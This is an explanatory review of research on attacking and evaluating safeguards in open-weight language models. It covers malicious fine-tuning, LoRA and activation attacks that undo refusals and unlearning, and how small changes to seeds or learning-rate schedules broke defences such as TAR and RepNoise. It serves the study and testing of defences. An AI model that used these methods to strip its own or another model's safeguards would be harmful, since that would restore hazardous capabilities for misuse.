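The competing-objectives attack, which frames requests so that being helpful conflicts with being cautious, was the most harmful attack for 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who could run only one attack might choose this one, but would miss the worst result for the other seven models.

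Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, had opposite effects in two model families. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for its base model, and the other Qwen3 sizes were similar. In the Llama 3 family, the assistant versions scored higher than their base models, most clearly at one billion weights and only very slightly at three and eight billion.

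The three parts of the StrongREJECT score help explain this. The attacked Qwen3-4B refused more often than its base model (15% of requests, against 9%) and wrote slightly worse answers when it complied. The eight-billion-weight Llama models both refused 10% of requests, but the assistant model's answers were slightly more specific and convincing than the base model's. Hossain and colleagues also read ten responses from each of several models. Before the attack, the Llama base models often continued the user's text instead of answering it, and they still did so to some extent afterwards. A model can therefore get a higher harm score because it is better at answering, rather than because its safeguard was weaker.

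The same issue affects comparisons between models of different sizes. Qwen3-0.6B-Base looks more resistant than Qwen3-8B-Base mainly because its harmful answers are lower in quality. It averaged 0.76 after malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the larger model, although the two refused at similar rates (12% and 10%).

The score before the attack also matters. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 without any tampering, so its worst score of 0.90 reflects its weak initial refusals more than the power of the attack. Readers could not tell this from the final score alone.

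### Defences against strong and weak attacks

The five published defences did little against malicious fine-tuning. One of them, CRL, trains the model to give harmful prompts similar internal representations, so that it cannot distinguish them well enough to answer in detail. CRL lowered the average harm score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but after malicious attacks the score was 0.85, the same as for the undefended model. CRL may therefore still help users who fine-tune a model carelessly.

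TAR, the defence that trains against simulated fine-tuning attacks, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But before any attack, the TAR model scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Of its responses, 22% lacked the answer letter that the prompt required. When a language model graded the responses more leniently, accuracy rose only to 24%, so most of the drop was a real loss of ability.

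Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models themselves. Four defences left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Even so, harm scores after the attacks stayed at 0.70 or higher. Hossain and colleagues' version of TAR lowered the average malicious score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

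This comparison favours the attacker, who got 40 trials, while the defences mostly used the default settings from their original papers. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they tuned two defences, Booster and a version of TAR. They also weakened the LoRA attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful. They chose the defence settings that best withstood the strongest attack of this kind, then searched again for attacks on the finished models. This new search matters because a defence tuned against one fixed attack may fail against a slightly different one.

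The tuned defences resisted some of these weak attacks. Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the Llama-3-8B base model both had a harm score of 0.56 after the weak attack. Booster lowered these scores to 0.07 and 0.41 respectively, and TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model scored at least 0.82. The verdict on Booster therefore depends almost entirely on the threat model. It could be useful against light or accidental contamination of training data, but not against someone who has the weights and wants to remove the safeguard.

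### Two defences that looked durable

TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, show how much a verdict can depend on details that a paper barely mentions. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations for harmful questions resemble random noise. According to Qi and colleagues, RepNoise's designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

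TAR's designers, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, after testing 28 attacks. Their main version tries to remove hazardous knowledge. It begins with a form of unlearning and then trains the weights W on a sum of two losses:

minimize λ₁ · average of L₁(attack(W)) + λ₂ · L₂(W)

The average is over simulated fine-tuning attacks of up to 64 steps. L₁ is low if the model stays as uncertain as possible about the next token of hazardous text after the attack, and L₂ protects its performance on other text. Raising λ₁ from 1 to 4 lowered average WMDP-Bio accuracy after real attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered general accuracy on MMLU from 62.5% to 54.7%.

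An ordinary test would not have detected any benefit from the simulated attacks. The unlearned model scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio without them and 28.1% with them, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. After real fine-tuning attacks, the average score was 61.6% without the simulated attacks and 35.2% with them.

Qi and colleagues retested the published RepNoise and TAR models, mostly with attacks that the designers had claimed the models could withstand. Several small changes to the test set-up were enough to reverse the results.

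The first was the random seed, a number that here determines the order of the training examples. RepNoise's original test did not shuffle the data, so every run was identical. When Qi and colleagues shuffled it and ran each attack five times, at two of the three step sizes the most harmful run was about as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. TAR's original paper reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Over five seeds, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%.

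One run is not enough to show that a model resists an attack. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each seed, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.4, a single run misses the weakness 60% of the time, while five runs miss it about 8% of the time. An attacker can try again, so the attack's best result across several runs is the relevant one for security.

The training software also mattered. Both defences had been tested with their designers' own training code. With a widely used trainer, the same attacks on RepNoise succeeded more consistently, and those on TAR were generally more stable.

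Qi and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning a TAR model began with extremely large gradients, which probably made the first updates so big that they damaged the model. They made a small change to the attack's settings, increasing the step size more gradually at the start and reducing it again later. The attack then recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. TAR's durability may therefore have come partly from unstable training, which an attacker can avoid.

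The format of the questions and the method of reading the answers changed the result even without an attack. The first TAR model scored near 25% on WMDP-Bio when the evaluator took the most probable answer letter. Its accuracy rose above 45% when the evaluator used Llama 3's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or a person read the answer from the written response.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced this last weakness to biology text that had slipped into the data meant to preserve general ability. A revised model, trained on cleaned data, no longer showed it. But the revised model often wrote nonsense in response to harmless biology questions, such as what microbiology is. The table gives other side effects that Qi and colleagues found, in percent:

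| | Undefended | First TAR model | Revised TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |

An evaluator who checked only MMLU would have seen a drop of about ten points and missed that the model had lost almost all of its mathematical ability. The last row shows a separate safety problem, because a defence against biological misuse made the model more willing to answer other harmful requests.

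The choice of training data also reversed the verdict. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR models regained much of their accuracy on WMDP-Bio after training on the same data the designers used to preserve general ability. These recoveries are hard to reconcile with the claim that the defences had removed the information.

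Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that the order of the data matters. They found that the training software had overridden their chosen seeds, so every data order in their tests had occurred during TAR's own training. After they corrected this, TAR resisted consistently for 500 steps, but results varied at 1,000. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps and reports 26 attacks, each averaged over three seeds. Average WMDP-Bio accuracy after these attacks was 35.2% with TAR, 64.9% with the unlearning method RMU, and 70.5% without a defence. TAR therefore seems to slow many fine-tuning attacks, though the original claim was far too strong.

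However, the average hides the attacks that work. Only two of the original 28 attacks used LoRA, and LoRA largely broke the defence in the designers' own tests. Suppose two attacks restore accuracy to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 28%. The mean is (2 × 65 + 26 × 28) / 28, or about 31%, so the defence looks successful, even though an attacker would use one of the two working attacks and reach 65%.

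Tamirisa and colleagues also showed that TAR depends on which attacks are used in its training. When they left out attacks that train first on general text and then on hazardous text, attacks of this kind raised accuracy to 58.7% in testing. Accuracy reached only 29.7% under 500-step attacks when training included a 64-step version. Training on an expected type of attack can therefore help against longer versions of it, but tests similar to the training attacks will overstate how well the defence works against others.

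Qi and colleagues recommend that designers state exactly which attacks a defence should withstand, then use their knowledge of how the defence works to build attacks against it. They also advise repeating attacks with different seeds, measuring safety in more than one way, and checking a wide range of abilities. For security, Qi and colleagues put more weight on the worst result than on the average.

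### One final score or the whole attack

TamperBench reports the state of a model at the end of each trial. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, argue that this loses information, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. They test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and compute a "tamper resistance integral":

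TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

S(t) is the model's error rate on WMDP-Bio after t steps, C(t) is its average accuracy on three general tests, and T is the length of the attack. The published scores lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages over the attack (the integral divided by T). Without that division, they would run from about 70 to 180.

Suppose two models keep a general accuracy of 0.6 during the attack while their error rate falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so the product S · C falls from 0.42 to 0.18. If model A's product falls between steps 400 and 500, its average over the 500 steps is (4 × 0.42 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.396, where 0.30 is the midpoint of the fall. If model B's product falls within the first 100 steps, its average is (0.30 + 4 × 0.18) / 5 = 0.204. A test at step 500 would give both models 0.18.

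The integral also has a weakness, because a high error rate on biology questions may mean that a model never knew the subject. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.334 and the larger Qwen3-4B scored 0.284, but this difference could reflect how much biology each had learned rather than how well its safeguards resist tampering. Comparing each model with its own state before the attack would help separate these explanations.

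TAR came last, scoring 0.145 in the paper's results table and 0.161 in its text. Its average error rate on biology was 0.917, which is an accuracy of about 8%, far below chance. Its average accuracy on the general tests was only 14%. The model was apparently failing to give usable answers to questions of any kind, so its biology errors are poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.

TamperTest and TamperBench also score an attack differently when it destroys the model's general ability. TamperTest gives the model a lower resistance score, while TamperBench counts the loss against the attack, because the attacker wanted a useful model. TamperBench's approach makes more sense for a defence such as SEAM, which is supposed to ruin the model if someone trains it on harmful data. Under either approach, losing ability before any attack makes the model less useful to ordinary users.

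Small differences in the integral mean little. A Llama 3 model with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 model of the same size scored 0.316. Reducing only the number of examples per step from eight to four moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times that difference. Each test also used only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points.

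Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack, so a single measurement at the end can mislead. The integral of the scores over the whole attack can mislead too, because an attacker can save the model at every stage and keep the most harmful version that is still useful. A developer would learn more from the full curve of scores, with that version marked, than from either number.

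### What counts as a budget

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found that designers' papers report resistance to thousands of examples, while outside tests find resistance to only several hundred steps. They also note that evaluators measure attacks in tokens, steps, computation or effort. Some of the gap may come from these different units, since 10,000 examples take 1,250 steps at eight examples per step but only about 156 at 64 per step. TAR's correction from thousands of steps to hundreds is a real change, because both figures count steps.

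The units are related as follows:

- examples processed = steps × examples per step
- tokens = examples processed × tokens per example
- operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × tokens

The last line is a common rule of thumb for training all of a model's weights. TamperTest's attack runs for 500 steps with eight examples per step, or 4,000 examples. Some of Qi and colleagues' attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps with 64 examples per step, or 64,000 examples, which is twice as many steps but 16 times as many examples.

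With up to 2,048 tokens per example, TamperTest's attack processes at most 8.2 million tokens. For a model with eight billion weights, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations. A data-centre chip that sustains 1.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 45 minutes and cost a few dollars to rent. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably exclude attackers who could spend a large share of the cost of pretraining, since such attackers could train their own model. But a test of 500 steps covers only the bottom of the enormous range between a few dollars and that limit.

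Counting training steps is useful for comparing two attacks of the same kind on the same model, but not for comparing different kinds of attack. Removing a refusal direction with a low-rank edit takes no training steps, and an embedding attack may need a new search for every prompt. Measuring computation is fairer, but it leaves out memory, which is where LoRA saves most. The cost in money is easier for a decision-maker to understand, but it depends on the year and the price of hardware.

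None of these units includes the work of finding good settings or collecting data. An attacker who needs 40 trials has to run all 40 and have the skill to do so, while one who copies published settings needs only a single run. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need for training data hinders attackers. They also report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Once someone shares such a model, the next user only needs to download it, so the effort behind the first successful attack is a poor guide to the effort later users will need.

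## Telling recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge

Suppose an unlearned model fails a biology test, then passes it after an evaluator fine-tunes it. The fine-tuning may have uncovered knowledge that unlearning had only suppressed, or it may have taught the model the answers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that accuracy alone does not separate the two cases. A model with a hidden capability and a model that lacks it can score the same before training, and both can improve with more data. But an attacker may need little data and compute to bring out a hidden capability, while teaching a missing one takes more, in amounts that are easier to predict.

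### Testing on facts the attacker did not train on

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has removed this fact, the weights should look the same, apart from random variation in training, as they would if the true year had been 1949. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

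I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a fine-tuning attack. They collect facts that reveal almost nothing about one another and split them at random into a training set T and a held-out set V. They make the model unlearn both sets, fine-tune it on T, and test it on V. Knowing when Pac-Man came out does not help anyone guess when Juan Carlos became king of Spain, so training on T should not teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, undoing the suppression for T may also undo it for V. Benign relearning relies on a similar effect, but here the random split makes it easier to rule out that fine-tuning taught the model the facts it was tested on.

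The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack

Suppose that after the training, the original model answers 75% of the held-out questions correctly, while the unlearned model rises from 30% to 66%. The recovery rate is 66 / 75 = 88%. Since each question has four options, a model that knew nothing would still score about 25%, so the recovery rate could be about 33% even if no knowledge was recovered. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives (66 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 82%. The published ratio therefore somewhat overstates recovery.

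Deeb and Roger used four datasets:

- Years contains major events of the 20th century and their dates.
- MMLU supplies general-knowledge questions, grouped into categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity, after aggressive filtering to remove near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

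Each attack used 628 questions for training and 157 for testing. The researchers mainly tested Llama-3-8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. They limited the loss of accuracy on retained material to 5%. For the three datasets of knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Even when they applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, the attack still recovered much of the Years data.

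The test could miss knowledge if each fact were hidden separately, so Deeb and Roger built a difficult case. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to suppress some of the birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the suppressed birthdays and stayed at 82% on the rest. The attack quickly raised accuracy on the suppressed birthdays to 83%, so the method can find selectively hidden facts, at least in a model built for the purpose. A low recovery rate still doesn't prove removal, because different facts might be hidden in different layers.

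Later researchers use the same test to compare unlearning methods, and the choice of score matters there too. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) favors held-out accuracy after the attack over the gain during it. If one model rises from 30% to 60% and another from 50% to 65%, the second gains less but ends up with more of the knowledge.

### The birthdays that did not come back

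In the first version of Deeb and Roger's paper, the attack also recovered the random birthdays. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and the researchers found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After they corrected the error, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, but remained high for RMU.

As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same training to a model that had never learned any of the birthdays. Its best accuracy on the held-out names was 31.2%, slightly above guessing. If the original model answered nearly all the questions, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what a model that never learned the birthdays would achieve. Two of the methods therefore seem to have removed most of the information.

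Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so that its effects are easy to reverse, as Jain and colleagues found in their toy models. Random birthdays may also be easier to delete because they are unconnected to anything else the model knows. The finding comes from a single dataset, and Xiang and colleagues did recover much of what their models had unlearned about invented authors. Even so, benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may make unlearning look more reliable than it would be for dangerous knowledge from pretraining.

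### Controls that never saw the data

The held-out test works only if the two sets of facts are independent, and it is easy to miss when they aren't. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They trained it on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU and tested it on others. Its accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that the questions contain patterns that help a model guess. An unlearned model might improve for the same reason, and an evaluator could mistake this for recovery.

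The remedy, as with soft tokens and probes, is to run the same attack on a model that was never trained on the data. Only the unlearned model's additional gain over that model is evidence of hidden knowledge. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for image classifiers. After unlearning, the classifiers' accuracy on the forgotten images was about 50%. Further training on only the retained images raised it to nearly 100% for a wide variety of unlearning methods. Classifiers retrained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same further training. Learning from other images is apparently enough to classify half of the forgotten images correctly, so the other half of the score must have come from traces of the forgotten images.

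*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar control for language models. It uses TOFU and measures how much of the forgotten answers each model would reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a Llama model with three billion weights.

| | Before the attack | Trained on retained facts | Trained on forgotten facts | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
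| Never had the facts | 0.064 | 0.071 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.054 | 0.123 | 0.139 | 0.755 |
| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.120 | 0.331 | 0.222 | 0.497 |

Before the attack, the RMU model scored slightly lower than the control, a model that never had the facts, and seemed to have forgotten them completely. The attack raised its score from 0.054 to 0.755. The last column would be hard to interpret without the first row, because the attacker trains on some of the facts that the test covers. The control barely improved under this training, so the training was far too brief to teach the facts, and nearly all of the RMU model's rise must be recovery.

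An unlearned model can also recover less than the control. *UNO* (2025) compares image generators after a short attack with 20 examples. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a model retrained without it, while on photographs of faces, every unlearned model produced more. Unlearning can evidently make a subject harder to learn than it is for a model never trained on it.

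### Skills, and counting bits

Held-out facts are no help when the worry is a skill. Programming exercises all draw on the same abilities, so nobody can divide them into two independent sets. Donoway and colleagues suggest measuring how much information the model absorbs during training. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L the loss of the finished model on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

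EDL = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ − n · L

If the losses are measured in bits, the result is the number of bits of generally useful information that went from the data into the weights.

Suppose a model trains on 100 questions with four options each. It starts by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits per question, and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits. If the loss stays at 2 for five questions and then drops to 0.2, the total is 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 bits. Subtracting the 20 bits that the trained model would lose over 100 questions gives an EDL of 9 bits. If the loss instead falls steadily over all 100 questions, the total is about 110 bits and the EDL about 90. The model ends up equally good in both cases, but in the first it needed much less information and is more likely to have had the skill already. The measure is not decisive, because a single example can sometimes teach a simple rule, and an early drop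 in the loss may only mean that the model has learned the answer format. Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models.

Feng and colleagues use similar arithmetic to argue that even a prompt can supply answers. They examined an attack in which an algorithm optimized a prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000. Such a prefix can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. With the prefix, the model answered nearly 55% of about 1,300 WMDP-Bio questions correctly. Writing down that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, so the prefix could in principle have held them all. But the algorithm used fewer than ten questions to optimize the prefix, so it is hard to see how it could have found the other answers unless they were still in the model.

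### Models that never learned the subject

Retraining a large language model from scratch is usually too expensive to do as a control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did it for models with 6.9 billion weights to find out whether leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining protects a model better than removing it later.

The filter had two stages. The first flagged any document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on biology with dangerous uses. In the second, a small classifier checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. Even the version that needed the most computation added less than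 1% to the computation used for training. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general ability.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers about the filtered subject, for up to 10,000 steps. For comparison, they also attacked unfiltered models defended by circuit breaking, in some cases combined with latent adversarial training. Before any attack, these defences had suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning longest, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences.

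A second attack gives better evidence of what the models knew. The researchers fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, which could hardly teach the subject but might restore suppressed knowledge. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had nothing to recover.

### How quickly a model learns

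The filtered models' resistance looks less impressive when measured in dollars. The long attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost between $100 and $200 at a rental price of three to six dollars per chip-hour. The filtered models withstood that attack, so an attacker using the same method would have to spend more, and attacking larger models would also cost more. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands.

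They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests, which include the papers used in the attack, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. How much of this material an attacker needs is unknown.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that ignorance explains the filtered models' resistance. Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and fine-tuning works faster from some of them than from others. The researchers rescaled the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models without changing the models' answers, then fine-tuned them for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

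| | Questions used in training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After rescaling, the filtered model learned its training questions as well as the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance by itself. The held-out results support this less clearly, because the filtered model still scored six points lower than the unfiltered one. That gap could reflect missing knowledge or chance, given how much the runs varied. The experiment was also much shorter than the attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

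The model in the last row was pretrained on the dangerous material, yet it did worse on the held-out questions than the ordinary filtered model, which was not. A short fine-tuning attack can therefore miss knowledge that a model has, so slow recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge is absent.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested smaller models and found that filtering made them much less resistant to relearning. The researchers removed medical documents from the pretraining data and counted how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. A model with about one billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU. It needed 2.09 million when the researchers also interrupted pretraining at regular intervals to train the model against some of the removed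 documents. These figures are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary. Still, the increase to 2.09 million suggests that developers can make a subject harder to teach, in addition to leaving it out of the pretraining data.

### Whether multiple-choice scores overstate recovery

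Most of these results come from multiple-choice tests, which a model can partly pass without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, far more than random guessing. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right.

The researchers therefore also reported results on the other 868 questions. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strictly filtered one 34.7%, compared with 52.8% and 39.9% on the full test. They also used a version that never shows the model the options together and requires it to assign the right answer a higher probability than each wrong one. The filtered model scored 24.4% on this version, no better than guessing. Perturbing the activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly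 far but did not work in the other format. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation taught the models to exploit the options.

An independent researcher looked at the reasoning behind recovered answers in unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Removing a direction associated with the forgotten subject from the activations raised one RMU model's WMDP-Bio score from 28.0% to 53.9% and a related model's from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then had the models explain answers that had changed from wrong to right. Only 40% of the first model's explanations and 47% of the second's supported the chosen answer. The others contradicted it or gave no reason for it.

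Even for questions that the models had answered correctly all along, only 63% and 60% of the explanations supported the answer, apparently because unlearning had damaged the models' ability to explain anything, including what they knew. Weak explanations for recovered answers therefore do not mean that more than half of the recovery was false. Explanations supported recovered answers about two-thirds to three-quarters as often as they supported answers that were never lost. These figures are rough because the samples were small.

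Other results from the same project show why an evaluator should read the model's text and check its general ability. One model's score rose from 26.6% to 56.4% while everything it wrote was incoherent. Another's rose from 26.4% to 54.1% after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training had probably repaired general damage. The RMU model is a much clearer case of recovery, because the same mathematics training raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, close to the original model's 73.2%, while its MMLU score fell slightly.

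Multiple-choice scores can also understate a model's knowledge if the attack and the test use different formats. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when they have the same format as the unlearning data. The best protection against overstating or understating knowledge is to give a control model the same test in the same format, since shortcuts in the questions should help both models.

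### When the distinction matters

A developer who claims to have deleted information from a model needs to know whether a recovered answer was still in the model or was learned during the test. If someone has asked a company to remove their address from a model, and the address comes back after training on other people's addresses, the deletion failed. Training on the address itself would show nothing, because the model could have learned it then. Researchers also need to know whether an unlearning method removes information or hides it in order to improve the method. For a closed model, the distinction matters because a prompt may bring out hidden knowledge but not knowledge that the model never had.

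Someone who has the weights can use recovered and newly taught knowledge equally well, so the risk from an open-weight model depends on how much data, money and skill it takes to produce a dangerous version by any route. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach could be sufficient.

An attacker may be able to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt instead of training it into the weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested the models with and without the paper abstract containing each answer. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, because they could still read and reason about a subject they had not been trained on. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied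 the abstract.

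## Whether tampering results predict failures under ordinary prompts

People who use a closed model through its public interface cannot fine-tune it or change its activations, so tampering tests help its developer only if they predict what untried prompts could do. The comparison with a building's factor of safety makes it plausible that they do, but does not prove it. Che and colleagues tested whether they do by running prompt attacks and tampering attacks on the same models.

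### Eleven attacks on 65 unlearned models

The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 1,600 passages of hazardous biology as the forget set and up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. They saved eight versions of the model at regular intervals during each method's training, so some versions had forgotten much less than others. They also included a TAR model that its designers had published, for a total of 65 models.

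The eight methods are circuit breaking, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, RepNoise, TAR, gradient difference, ELM and PB&J. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain term. ELM trains the model to write like someone who does not know the subject. PB&J looks for changes to the activations that hurt performance on the forget set as much as possible and on other text as little as possible.

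Five attacks searched for prompts. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to swap tokens, BEAST builds a string out of tokens that the model finds probable, and PAIR has a second language model revise a suffix repeatedly. The researchers wrote the fifth prompt by hand. The six tampering attacks were:

- perturbing the input embeddings
- perturbing the activations at layer 5
- pruning 15% of the weights
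- LoRA fine-tuning on Wikipedia text (benign fine-tuning)
- LoRA fine-tuning on biology papers
- full fine-tuning on biology papers

Every attack was universal, meaning that it used a single string, perturbation or change to the weights for all the test questions. This makes it hard for an attack to dictate the answer to each question. The tampering attacks took less computation to construct. GCG needed between 5,120 and 25,600 forward passes, while each attack on the embeddings or activations needed 600 forward and 600 backward passes.

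### The unlearning score

To avoid rewarding a method that merely damages the model, Che and colleagues subtract any loss of utility from the loss of hazardous knowledge:

S = [(B − B′) − (U − U′)] / (B − 0.25)

B and B′ are the WMDP-Bio accuracies before and after unlearning, U and U′ are the utilities before and after, and 0.25 is the accuracy of random guessing. A model scores 1 if its WMDP-Bio accuracy falls to 0.25 and it loses no utility, and the original model scores 0.

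Utility is a weighted average of three tests. MMLU and AGIEval, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, each count for a quarter. MT-Bench, which grades longer written answers, counts for half. For the original model and the best RMU version, the averages are:

- U = 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525
- U′ = 0.25 × 0.59 + 0.25 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.5925

RMU lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, so its score is ((0.70 − 0.26) − 0.06) / 0.45 = 0.84.

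The unlearning score gives heavy weight to written answers. TAR's MT-Bench score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, which brought its unlearning score down to 0.09. The unlearning score would have been 0.71 if MMLU were the only measure of utility.

### What prompts found and what tampering found

The table shows WMDP-Bio accuracy for the version of each method with the highest unlearning score.

| | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
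|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

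An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that circuit breaking had removed nearly all of the knowledge, but after tampering, the same model came within four points of the original model's accuracy. RMU scored 0.34 under the best prompt attack and 0.57 under the best tampering attack. ELM scored 0.38 and 0.71, and the original model also scored 0.71 after tampering. Only TAR's score stayed low, and that model could barely write a coherent answer.

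Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 steps, although four of the paper's nine fine-tuning runs used 400 examples and lasted 25 or 50 steps. The conclusion does not depend on these longer runs, because a single step on 64 passages of non-hazardous biology raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. One step on such text could hardly have taught the model the answers, so most of this gain must be recovered knowledge.

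### Whether the attacks exploit the same weakness

Each of the 65 models has eleven results, one for each attack. Principal component analysis finds the few combinations of these results that best reproduce the differences between models. One combination would be enough if all the attacks exploited the same weakness, while eleven would be needed if they exploited unrelated ones. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation, and Che and colleagues infer that the attacks work by related mechanisms.

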